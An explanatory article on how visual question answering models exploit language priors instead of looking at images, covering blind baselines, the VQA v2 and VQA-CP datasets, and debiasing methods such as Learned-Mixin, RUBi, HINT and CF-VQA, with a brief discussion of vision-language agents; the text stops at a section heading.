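# Do the lessons of language-prior shortcuts in visual question answering carry over to reasoning agents?

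## How a model can answer about an image without looking at it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" or "Is this man wearing shoes?" It became a standard test of machine vision after *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced some 614,000 questions about 205,000 photographs. Early systems got much of their score from statistical patterns in the questions and answers, and relatively little from the pictures. Much later research tried to detect and correct this. By 2026, systems that take in images also reason at length in text, use tools and move robots, and nobody has settled how much of the earlier work applies to them.

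People writing questions for the 2015 dataset were told to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that required the image. Ten other people answered each question, and a machine's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it. Even so, a network given only the question scored 50.4%, and adding the image raised the score to 57.8%. People scored 40.8% without the image (on a slightly different selection of the test data) and 83.3% with it. The network presumably did better than people without the image because it had trained on the dataset's answers and they had not seen them. It could learn, for instance, that "2" makes up about a quarter of the answers that are numbers.

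Such a network learns a language prior, the distribution of answers given the question alone, P(answer | question), which a model can use without the image. A blind baseline is a model that researchers train or test without the image to measure how well it scores from the question alone. The priors in the 2015 data were strong. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites the finding that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "what sport is".

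### What the picture is worth

Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the problem with the question "What colour is the banana?" Suppose the training data contain this question 100 times, each time with a different photograph, and the right answer is "yellow" in 90 of them. A model that always answers "yellow" scores 90% without ever receiving a photograph. Learning to find the fruit and allow for shadows and bad light would add at most ten percentage points.

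Training usually minimizes log loss rather than maximizing accuracy. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. If the other ten bananas are green, a blind model that puts 90% on yellow and 10% on green has a loss of 0.15 bits on each yellow banana and 3.32 bits on each green one, an average of 0.47 bits. A model that reads the colour off every photograph has a loss of zero. Using the photographs therefore reduces the loss by 0.47 bits per question, compared with one bit if half the bananas were green.

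The general statement needs three letters: Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The expected log loss of any predictor is the entropy of the answer given what the predictor receives, plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) sets out this decomposition, in which the penalty falls to zero for an ideally trained predictor. The best possible blind model thus pays H(A|Q), and the best possible sighted model pays H(A|Q,V). The most an image can save is the difference between them, which is the conditional mutual information:

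I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) ≤ H(A|Q)

The inequality holds because conditional entropy is never negative. It is zero only when the question and image together determine the answer, and in that case the image adds exactly H(A|Q) of information. If the question nearly determines the answer, H(A|Q) is small and training gives a model little incentive to use the image, whatever its architecture. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, made the same point with questions about the colour of the sky, where a model can learn to ignore the picture without doing significantly worse in training. They also noted that the information the image adds can't be properly estimated by taking the uncertainty of a trained network that sees only the question and subtracting that of one that also sees the image. The difference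 resembles the right quantity, but the two networks need not be consistent with each other.

A model can fall well below this upper bound. On "how many" questions, the 2015 network did slightly worse with the image (40.3%) than without it (43.8%), while people improved from 30.5% without the image to 86.3% with it. The images contained plenty of information about counts, but the network received only a summary of the whole scene and could not extract the counts from it. Weak incentive to use the image and weak ability to interpret it can produce the same result, so we can't tell them apart from the score.

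The blind banana model does badly when the statistics change. On a test in which half the bananas are green, its accuracy drops to 50% and its log loss rises to 1.74 bits, worse than the one bit it would get by guessing at even odds. The model has used the word "banana" as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to decision rules that do well on data resembling the training set and fail on data that differ systematically from it. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by location. Once the location is known, shape adds no information about the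 label, so nothing in the data could teach the network to prefer shape. The banana data, by contrast, contain ten examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

This is why an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training set, is a poor measure of whether a model uses the image. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) complained in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models which memorise "2" for "how many" and "white" for "what color" look acceptable on such a test. The VQA v2 and VQA-CP datasets were attempts to prevent models from scoring well this way.

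A model can reasonably use a prior when answering. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two answers by how much more likely the image is under one answer than under the other. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 that a banana is yellow rather than green. If a dim photograph is four times as likely to come from a green banana as from a yellow one, the odds still favor yellow by 9 to 4, and "yellow" is the sensible answer. If a clear photograph is a hundred times as likely to come from a green banana, the odds favor green by 100 to 9, and a model that still answers "yellow" has failed.

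Visual grounding therefore means that the output depends on the relevant content of the image and changes when that content changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) adds that the answer should stay the same under edits that don't change the right answer. Counterfactual pairs, two images with the same question but different right answers, test the first requirement directly. A blind baseline is a less direct test, because a high score without the images shows that a system could pass without seeing them, but not whether a particular model used the images when it had them. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) partly addresses this by asking each model every question twice, first without the image and then with it. It keeps only the questions that the model got wrong without the image, and counts how often the model gives the same wrong answer with it.

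### Unseen, unused or overridden

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers showed five vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) pictures of animals with an extra leg and asked them to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

At least three different faults would produce this error. The model's internal representation of the image may not include the extra leg, so the model gives the familiar answer, "four". The representation may include the leg, but nothing that produces the answer uses it. Or the leg may raise the score for "five", but not enough to overtake "four". A better image encoder helps only with the first fault. The other two call for better routing of the evidence or less weight on the competing cue. The answers alone don't show which fault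 occurred, but the models did even worse on birds (1.01%), whose thin legs are harder to make out, so the first fault probably explains some of the errors.

Learning more requires looking inside the model, as *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) did for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. A VLM cuts the image into patches and turns them into "visual tokens", which its language model processes alongside the words. In the models studied, these tokens come before the question and cannot be influenced by it, so any information they contain comes from the image. At each layer, the researchers passed the visual tokens through the part of the model that normally chooses the next word, and checked whether the right word (such as "yellow") ranked above the alternatives in the region of the object. A small classifier then used these rankings to judge whether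 the tokens contained the evidence for the answer.

By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because the classifier also makes mistakes, the researchers estimated how much these could distort the results, using images altered to make the evidence easier or harder to see. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which depend on an assumption about how the classifier behaves on such images. The result of an intervention is perhaps more persuasive. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not. For these two models, then, failure to see the evidence explains only a minority of the mistakes. Both have about 7 billion parameters, and simple attributes are an easy case, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or harder questions.

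Veikherman and colleagues count unused and overridden visual information together. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) comes closer to separating them by comparing, layer by layer, the model's internal scores for the answer in the picture and the answer the prior favours. How strongly the model encoded the visual fact hardly predicted whether it would answer correctly (a correlation of 0.198), while the gap between the two scores at the last layer predicted it well (0.847). The weak correlation is more informative, because the model picks its answer from the final scores and a strong correlation there is expected. Model size also seems to matter. In the InternVL2 family, the visual answer beat the prior on colour questions 58% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion.

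A third study shows how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a photograph of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model may fill in "volleyball". The researchers took cases where four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters chose a wrong word without the image and kept it when shown the image, then asked them simpler questions. On the equivalent of "Is soccer being played in the image?", the models were right in 64% to 93% of these cases. On questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?", they were right in only 16% to 30%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the prior can override evidence the model has correctly recognised. They may well be right, but the correct answer was always yes to the first kind of question and always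 no to the second, so a model biased towards "yes" would produce much the same pattern.

### From a list of answers to an agent

The 2015 network was a classifier. One part turned the photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and another turned the question into a second list. The network combined the two lists and, in one step, chose one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Those 1,000 accounted for about 83% of all the answers in that data, and the network could not give any others.

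A modern vision-language model (VLM) generates its answer piece by piece, in free-form text, because it is built around a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. The 2015 network learned its prior from the VQA training set, but a VLM also inherits one from its language model, as *CounterCount* (2026) points out. The language model's training text mentions yellow bananas many times, so the VLM has a prior about their color before it is trained on any photographs. Rebalancing a dataset of image questions does not remove this inherited prior.

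Many VLMs also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before its answer or action. A common way to train such models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model samples answers, an automatic check decides which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes a version for images in which the model writes its reasoning, puts its final answer in a marked box, and earns a reward only if the contents of the box match the known answer. This basic reward does not depend on what the model writes about the picture in its reasoning.

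An embodied agent perceives and acts in a physical or simulated environment. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns images and an instruction into actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that builders usually start from a trained vision-language model and teach it to output movements. At each step, the VLA takes in camera images, the instruction and, for a robot arm, readings of the robot's own joints. It returns a movement or a short series of movements, then gets new images. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some builders mix web VQA data into the robot training to preserve the model's general knowledge, which links VLAs directly to the older field. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the roles of vision and language can also be reversed in robots, with a familiar scene overriding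 the instruction.

An agent differs from the old classifier in three ways that directly affect the shortcut. First, it reads the text it writes. A line in the trace saying that bananas are yellow becomes another verbal cue for later steps, but a line recording a green patch on the skin puts the visual evidence into text, the form a language model handles best. Second, it trains on rewards as well as labels. A lucky guess earns the same reward as careful inspection, though a model that samples many attempts may also find some in which inspection leads to the reward. Third, it sees the results of its actions. If a gripper closes on air where the cup usually stands, the next image shows the cup somewhere else, though this helps only if the policy uses the image.

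Each of these could strengthen the old shortcut or weaken it, and which one happens cannot be settled by argument alone. The question is whether extended reasoning and reinforcement learning worsen failures of visual grounding, reduce them, or change their kind. Most of the controlled evidence on training comes from open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

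## VQA v2 and VQA-CP, the tests that exposed language priors

An early sign of the problem came from DAQUAR, a small dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained one network on it with the images and another without them. The network with images answered 19.43% of the questions correctly, and the one without answered 17.15%. People who saw the photographs scored 50.20%, and people who had to guess scored between 7% and 8%. On a reduced version of DAQUAR with only 37 kinds of object, one variant of the network did better without the images (32.32%) than with them (29.27%), but that test had only 297 questions, so the difference was about nine answers.

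The small gap between blind and sighted networks on DAQUAR may be partly due to weak image features, as well as to a strong language prior. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (Ren, Kiros and Zemel, 2015) reports that a blind network scored 32.73% on DAQUAR and a sighted one 34.41%. On COCO-QA, a dataset the researchers generated from image captions, the scores were 36.76% and 53.31%. COCO-QA had a weaker prior, because they had removed the most common answers, and it had far more training data. They also suspected that the sighted network's image features suited DAQUAR poorly, because the features were learned from ImageNet, whose photographs look little like DAQUAR's cluttered rooms.

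The 2015 VQA dataset had about fifty times as many questions, but adding the image still raised accuracy by only about seven points. The gain varied widely by question type. The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained improved from 78.4% to 80.5% on yes/no questions, and from 30.0% to 43.1% on questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number.

Yes/no questions were easy to guess because people wrote them while looking at the photographs. Someone who sees a clock tower may ask whether there is one in the picture, but hardly anyone asks this about a picture without one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." scored 87%. The bias can also favor "no". In a clipart version of the dataset, *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) reports that answering "no" to the 22 questions beginning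 "are there leaves on" scored 98%, because people mention the leaves when the tree is bare.

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) measured how often networks repeated an answer when the image changed. It used 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard network gave the same answer to at least half of the images. Two newer networks with attention, which gives more weight to some regions of the image than to others, did so for 42% and 40%. The paper also tested shortened questions and found that the standard network had already settled on its final answer halfway through 40% of them.

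Repeating an answer can be correct, since some questions in the dataset nearly always have the same answer. "What covers the ground?" is asked only about pictures of snow. On questions where the standard network gave the same answer for just over half of the images, it was right 56% of the time, slightly more than its average of 54%.

### Two images for every question

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove such biases by changing the data. They gave workers a clipart scene and a yes/no question about it, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Each question then had two nearly identical scenes, one for "yes" and one for "no".

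Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by extending the idea to photographs and to all kinds of question. They could not edit photographs this way, so they searched for suitable ones. For each image in the 2015 dataset, they found the 24 most similar images by comparing features computed by a vision network. A worker saw these 24 along with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For instance, "What is the woman doing?" only makes sense for a picture with a woman in it. Ten other people then answered the question about the new image. The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original.

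In the earlier banana example, suppose that every photograph gets a partner of the other colour. There are now 200 photographs, 100 of each colour. The best blind model's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, and the most an image can reduce uncertainty about the answer, H(A|Q), rises from 0.47 bits to one bit. For any perfectly paired question, each answer is right for at most one image in each pair, so no answer can have a probability above one half, and the entropy must be at least one bit.

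The real dataset fell short of this. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 images was suitable. Goyal and colleagues give the example of bananas, which are rarely pictured in any color but yellow. Pairing therefore tends to fail on some of the questions with the strongest priors. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer among the ten new ones was the same as before. Even so, the entropy of the answers within each question type rose by 56% on average.

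Goyal and colleagues found that networks trained on the 2015 dataset did clearly worse on VQA v2. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the 2015 network fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Part of the fall could be due to harder images, because the two photographs in a pair resemble each other, but priors probably explain most of it. The blind network, which doesn't see the images, fell by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%. The losses were also largest on the questions that had been easiest to guess. MCB lost 10.8 points on yes/no questions and 3.3 on those with answers other than yes, no or a number.

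Training on VQA v2 recovered some of MCB's lost accuracy. MCB reached 56.1% with a balanced training set about the size of the original, and 59.1% with the full set, which is twice as large. More of the recovery came from the extra data than from the balancing.

VQA v2 still contained considerable bias. A blind network trained on it scored 67.0% on yes/no questions, compared with 61.2% for always answering "yes". With perfect pairing, both would score 50% if people always agreed on the answer. Some of the excess comes from unpaired questions and some from the scoring rule, which gives partial credit for an answer that only one or two people chose. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* that "2" was still the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the training set, down only slightly from 31%. When models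 got such questions wrong, they mostly gave the numbers that had been most common in training.

### Scoring both images together

Pairs also allow a stricter score called pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model answers correctly about both images. If every pair shows one yellow banana and one green one, a blind model that always answers "yellow" is right about one image in each, so it scores 50% on single images and zero on pairs.

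On the balanced clipart test, a network that received a summary of the whole scene scored 65.9% on single scenes, no better than a blind network at 66.0%, and its pair accuracy was 3.2%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on balanced data, its score on single scenes rose only to 71.0%, but its pair accuracy rose to 23.1%. The pair accuracy of a version that focused on the objects named in the question rose from 9.8% to 34.7%.

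If a model answers a share s of single images correctly, its pair accuracy must lie between 2s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and s. A model with 90% single-image accuracy must therefore have a pair accuracy of at least 80%, so scoring by pairs adds little. At 50%, pair accuracy can be anything from zero to 50%, and the single-image score is almost no evidence of whether the model uses the image. Most models of the time scored near the middle of the scale.

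A blind model is certain to score zero on pair accuracy only if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Tossing a coin on yes/no questions gets 25% of pairs right. A blind model that answers at random, choosing "yellow" 90% of the time and "green" otherwise, gets 9% of the banana pairs right (0.9 × 0.1). Language models that sample their words can therefore score above zero without using the image.

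A model's answer can also change between paired images for the wrong reason. Goyal and colleagues used VQA v2 to test an attention network trained on the 2015 data. It gave different answers to the two images in 40.1% of pairs, but got both right in only 13.5%. After training on balanced data, it got both right in 17.7% of pairs and still gave identical answers in about half.

### Changing the answers between training and test

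The priors left in VQA v2's training set were also in its test set, so a model could score higher by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the existing questions so that the common answers in training would be wrong in the test set. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from the 2015 data (VQA-CP v1) and another from VQA v2 (VQA-CP v2).

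VQA-CP combines the old training and validation sets. Each question belongs to one of 65 types according to its first few words, such as "What color is the" or "How many". Questions of the same type with the same answer form one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but "What color is the dog?" goes into a different group if the answer is "black".

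A program then went through the groups and assigned each whole group to training or test. It put the current group in the test set unless it was already in the training set. It kept a list of words that appeared in the openings and answers of the test groups but not yet in training. From the groups still unassigned, it picked the one that covered the most words on this list and put it in training. Once the test set had about a third of the data, the program put all remaining groups in training.

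Suppose the questions that begin "What color is the" have the answer "yellow" in the training set and "green" in the test set. A model that has learned to answer "yellow" after this opening will get the green bananas wrong. A model that learned what green looks like from other questions, perhaps ones that begin "What color are the", can still answer correctly. The program used its word list to make this possible. In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs.

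Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested five networks on VQA v2 and again on VQA-CP v2. The table gives the results as percentages. The two training sets were almost the same size, so a lack of data can't explain the results.

| Network | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.0 → 16.0 | 68.0 → 35.1 | 31.0 → 11.6 | 27.2 → 7.1 |
| 2015 network with images | 51.6 → 19.7 | 73.1 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 11.4 | 39.9 → 14.4 |
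| Neural module network (NMN) | 51.6 → 27.5 | 73.4 → 38.9 | 33.2 → 11.9 | 39.9 → 25.7 |
| Stacked attention network (SAN) | 52.0 → 25.0 | 68.9 → 38.4 | 34.6 → 11.1 | 43.8 → 21.7 |
| MCB | 59.7 → 36.3 | 77.9 → 41.0 | 37.5 → 12.0 | 51.8 → 40.6 |

On yes/no questions, every network scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. Weak image features can reduce a model's accuracy to chance but not well below it, so the networks must have been relying on something that favored the wrong answer. In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to questions beginning "Is there a" was "no" in training, but the correct answer in the test was "yes". The accuracy of all the networks on these questions fell by about 70%.

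MCB lost far fewer points than the rest on the "other" questions, dropping 11 where the 2015 network dropped 25. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that stronger visual processing, such as attention, explains the smaller drop. The two tests also ranked some networks differently. SAN uses the question to choose where to look in the image, while NMN assembles a network from small modules to suit each question. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2 but lower on VQA-CP. Choosing a model by its ordinary test score could therefore mean choosing the one that relied more on the prior.

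### GVQA and the separation of seeing from answering

Agrawal and colleagues thought that ordinary networks confuse two kinds of information in a question. "What color is the plate?" specifies both what to look for, the plate, and what kind of answer is acceptable, a color. A network that learns both together can learn that plates are white. Their own model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), handles the two in separate parts.

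The first part receives the question without its opening words, so it can't learn which answers usually follow "What color is the". It finds the relevant region of the image and runs about 2,000 small classifiers on it, each for one concept. For a picture of a dog, these might output "black", "dog" and "furry". The second part receives the whole question but no image, and predicts only the type of answer, from 50 clusters of related words. If it predicts a colour, the final part combines the two results and answers "black".

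The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it uses a simple grammatical rule to extract the word "shorts", then checks whether the classifiers have found any.

GVQA's designers built it from SAN, which makes SAN the natural baseline. GVQA scored 39.2% on VQA-CP v1 and SAN scored 26.9%. On VQA-CP v2 they scored 31.3% and 25.0%, and GVQA stayed ahead when the researchers repeated the split with three other random seeds. Nearly all of the gain was on yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 64.7% on VQA-CP v1 and SAN scored 35.3%. On "other" questions they scored almost the same, 24.9% and 24.7%. When the researchers replaced the grammatical rule with a trained network that read the entire question, GVQA's yes/no score dropped to 36.0% and it lost almost all of its advantage. GVQA seems to have done better mainly because its design kept the prior out of the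 yes/no answers, and seems to have been hardly any better than SAN at recognising what was in the picture.

GVQA scored lower than SAN on ordinary tests, with 51.1% against 55.9% on the 2015 data and 48.2% against 52.0% on VQA v2. Some loss is to be expected when the training set's priors also hold in the test set, since a model that doesn't rely on them loses some correct guesses. MCB, which had no protection against priors but used better image features, still beat GVQA overall on VQA-CP v2.

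### What each test can detect

Balanced pairs remove the language prior from the data to the extent that the pairing succeeds. Training on them encourages a model to use the images more, and pair accuracy measures whether its answers change when they should. But a low pair accuracy, like a low ordinary score, can result from either poor visual recognition or reliance on the prior.

VQA-CP is better at catching the use of a prior, because a model that relies on it falls below chance. But the test is severe, because each group goes entirely into training or test, so training may contain no example of a certain answer after a certain opening. A model that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule would learn prior odds heavily against that answer, and might reject it even when the photograph is fairly clear. A low score is therefore evidence that a model relies on the prior, but only weak evidence that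 it can't interpret the image. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can do well by reversing the answers it learned, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) showed. And VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, so a model could depend on some other shortcut without scoring lower.

VQA-CP works only if researchers control a model's training data, and they can't rearrange the text from which a modern model inherits its prior. Image pairs don't require that control, so they can still be used. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two images with two questions whose answers alternate, so a model fails if it gives the same answer to a question for both images, or the same answer to both questions about an image. *CounterCount* uses minimal edits, as the clipart scenes did, but with generated pictures. For example, it adds tails to a cat without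 changing the background or lighting, which removes much of the doubt about whether the second image is harder for some unrelated reason.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested whether vision-language models do better when they can compare an original image with an altered one. The models saw both images side by side and answered a question about the detail that differed. Some improved, but others hardly changed or gave the answer the prior favours even more often than when they saw the altered image alone.

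## The debiasing methods and the audits of their gains

Researchers soon published many debiasing methods to improve scores on VQA-CP. These methods change training or inference and aim to stop a model from relying on a known shortcut. The best reported scores rose from about 40% to well over 50%. Two audits in 2020 found that much of this improvement had little to do with the images. In one, models trained to look at random parts of the image made almost the same gains. In the other, guessing beat the published scores on yes/no questions.

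Most of the methods build on Bottom-Up Top-Down (UpDn), a network that detects objects in the image, weights them according to the question, and scores every candidate answer. Without debiasing, its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 is about 40%.

### An adversary that sees only the question

If a second network can guess the answer from a VQA network's encoding of the question (the list of numbers that represents it), the encoding must contain the language prior. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore attached a small question-only network, the adversary, and trained the two networks against each other on one expression:

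L(VQA) − λ·L(adversary)

Each L is a log loss, and λ sets the strength of the adversarial training. The adversary is trained to maximize the expression, which it does by answering well and so lowering its own loss. The VQA network is trained to minimize it, by answering well while changing the question encoding so that the adversary fails. In practice, this only requires flipping the sign of the gradient passed from the adversary back to the question encoder.

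The difficulty is that some of what the adversary uses is legitimate. A network should know that "What colour" calls for a colour, and if λ is too large the encoder discards even that. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term to counter this. It rewards the encoder when the adversary is unsure of the answer and the VQA network, which has the image, is confident:

H(adversary's answer) − H(VQA network's answer)

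With both terms, the older SAN network improved from 25.0% to 33.3% on VQA-CP v2. The encoding had lost information, since a question-only network could answer only 13.9% of the training questions from it, down from 24.8%. UpDn improved only from 39.7% to 41.2%. Its score on yes/no questions rose by 23 points, but its score on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number fell by 11, and better use of the image should not make a network worse at naming objects and colours.

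### Ensembles with a question-only model

A second group of methods lets a question-only model answer alongside the main model during training and removes it afterwards. The simplest is the bias product, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested along with several variants. They first trained a model that sees only the type of question, such as "What color is the". They then trained the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

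p̂(a) ∝ p(a) · b(a)

Here p is the main model's probability for answer a, b is the question-only model's, and p̂ is the combined probability used in the loss. This stage trains only the main model, which is then used alone at test time.

In the banana example, 90 bananas are yellow and 10 are green. If the main model has learned nothing yet, it gives yellow and green probabilities of 0.5 each, while the question-only model gives 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each color gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is then 0.105 on a yellow banana and 2.303 on a green one. Without the question-only model, it would be 0.693 on either. Adding the question-only model therefore concentrates training on the examples that the prior gets wrong.

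The sizes of the corrections show why this should work. Each example corrects the main model's scores by one minus the combined probability of the right answer, which is 0.1 for a yellow banana and 0.9 for a green one. With ninety yellow bananas and ten green ones, the corrections total 9 in each direction and cancel. The question alone therefore doesn't move the main model from even odds, and the model can reduce the loss only by using the photographs. Without the question-only model, the corrections would total 45 towards yellow and 5 towards green, and the main model would learn the prior.

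In terms of Bayes' rule, the question-only model supplies the prior odds and the main model learns how strongly the image favours each answer. Used alone, the main model lacks the prior, so it will do better than an ordinary model where the old prior no longer holds and somewhat worse where it does. For the dim photograph described earlier, the main model alone predicts green, while the two models together correctly predict yellow.

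The derivation assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, the cue in the question and the rest of the input are independent. Clark and colleagues showed what can happen when this assumption fails, using an artificial text task with three possible labels. They planted a cue to the label and a second marker that revealed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the question-only model's mistakes in advance. When the cue was unreliable, it gave the cued label a probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would have given it one third. Perhaps for a similar reason, the bias product hardly helped on VQA-CP v2, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 39.9%.

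Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, allows the main model to decide how far to trust the prior on each example:

log p̂(a) = log p(a) + g(x) · log b(a) + constant

The weight g(x) is never negative. At zero the prior has no effect, and at one the formula is the bias product. At a weight of two, the losses in the banana example become 0.012 and 4.41, which sharpens the contrast between common and rare answers. The trained model gave a weight of 4.65 to "Is this a black bear?", where the prior's answer, "no", was right. It gave zero to "Is this a photo or painting?", which starts with the same words but can't have "no" as an answer. Learned-Mixin scored 48.7%.

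The main model in Learned-Mixin can avoid debiasing by learning the prior itself and setting the question-only model's weight to zero. Clark and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that forces the question-only model to have some influence, which raised the score to 52.1%. They noted that they had chosen the penalty's strength on the test set because they had no other suitable data.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, trained both models at the same time and used a different way of combining them. The question-only branch produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the main model's scores are multiplied by it:

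masked scores = f(image, question) × σ(n(question))

In this formula, f gives the main model's scores, n is the question-only branch, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's banana example, the mask is high for "yellow", which reduces the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. On VQA-CP v2, the paper's base network improved from 38.5% to 47.1%. A simpler method, sampling training questions so that every answer to a given question type was equally common, reached 42.1%.

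### Supervising where the model looks

A third approach is meant to improve grounding directly. Earlier researchers had collected human attention maps by showing people a question and a blurred photograph, and recording which parts of the photograph they sharpened to answer. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained UpDn with these maps, which exist for about 6% of the VQA data.

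The obvious way to do this is to train the network's attention weights to match the maps. They tried it and found that it did nothing to reduce language bias. Attention determines which regions reach the later layers, but those layers can still ignore what they receive. HINT therefore works on sensitivity, which is how much the score of the right answer would change if the features of a region changed slightly. It ranks the detected regions once by human attention and once by the network's sensitivity, and then penalizes each pair of regions that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

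L = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ·L(VQA)

The sum runs over the misordered pairs, α is the sensitivity to a region, and L(VQA) is the ordinary loss. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy to 46.7%.

HINT doesn't control what wrong answers depend on. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a man eating a banana. The network answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, although the region that most influences this answer is the banana. Their method, SCR, has two steps. First it takes a small set of regions that probably matter and trains the network so that the right answer is more sensitive to at least one of them than to anything outside the set. Then it looks at up to five wrong answers that the network ranks above the right one, and penalizes their sensitivity to that key region:

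L(crit) = Σ w(a) · [S(a, r*) − S(a*, r*)]

Here r* is the key region, a* is the right answer, a is a wrong answer and S is sensitivity. The weight w(a) is small when a and a* mean nearly the same thing, so the network incurs only a small penalty for "cattle" when the answer is "cow". SCR scored 49.5% when the important regions came from people's written explanations of their answers, 49.1% when they came from the attention maps, and 48.5% when they came only from the nouns in the question and answer. In hindsight, these small differences suggest that the human guidance mattered little.

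### Subtracting the prior when the model answers

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) objected in *Counterfactual VQA* that removing the question-only branch after training also removes useful context, such as the fact that "what colour" needs a colour. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its effect at test time. It takes each answer's score given both question and image, subtracts the score given only the question, with a constant replacing everything else, and chooses the answer with the largest difference. Niu and colleagues showed that RUBi and Learned-Mixin fit the same framework with a different subtraction, and that switching RUBi to CF-VQA's subtraction raised its score from 47.1% to 54.7%. One version of CF-VQA scored 55.1% with the same constant for every answer, but only 27.5% when the constant could differ between answers. Researchers later used a related subtraction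 to steer robots.

Niu and colleagues also collected the published results, so readers can compare the methods on the same network. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

| Method added to UpDn | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| Question-only adversary | 41.2 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 67.1 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
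| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| HINT | 46.7 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 |
| SCR | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 |
| CF-VQA | 53.6 | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 |

Every method improved yes/no accuracy by at least 23 points. Only two methods beat plain UpDn on the "other" questions, where guessing is hardest, and neither did so by more than two points. Accuracy on counting questions barely improved, except with the penalty that Clark and colleagues had tuned on the test set.

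### Random cues work as well as human ones

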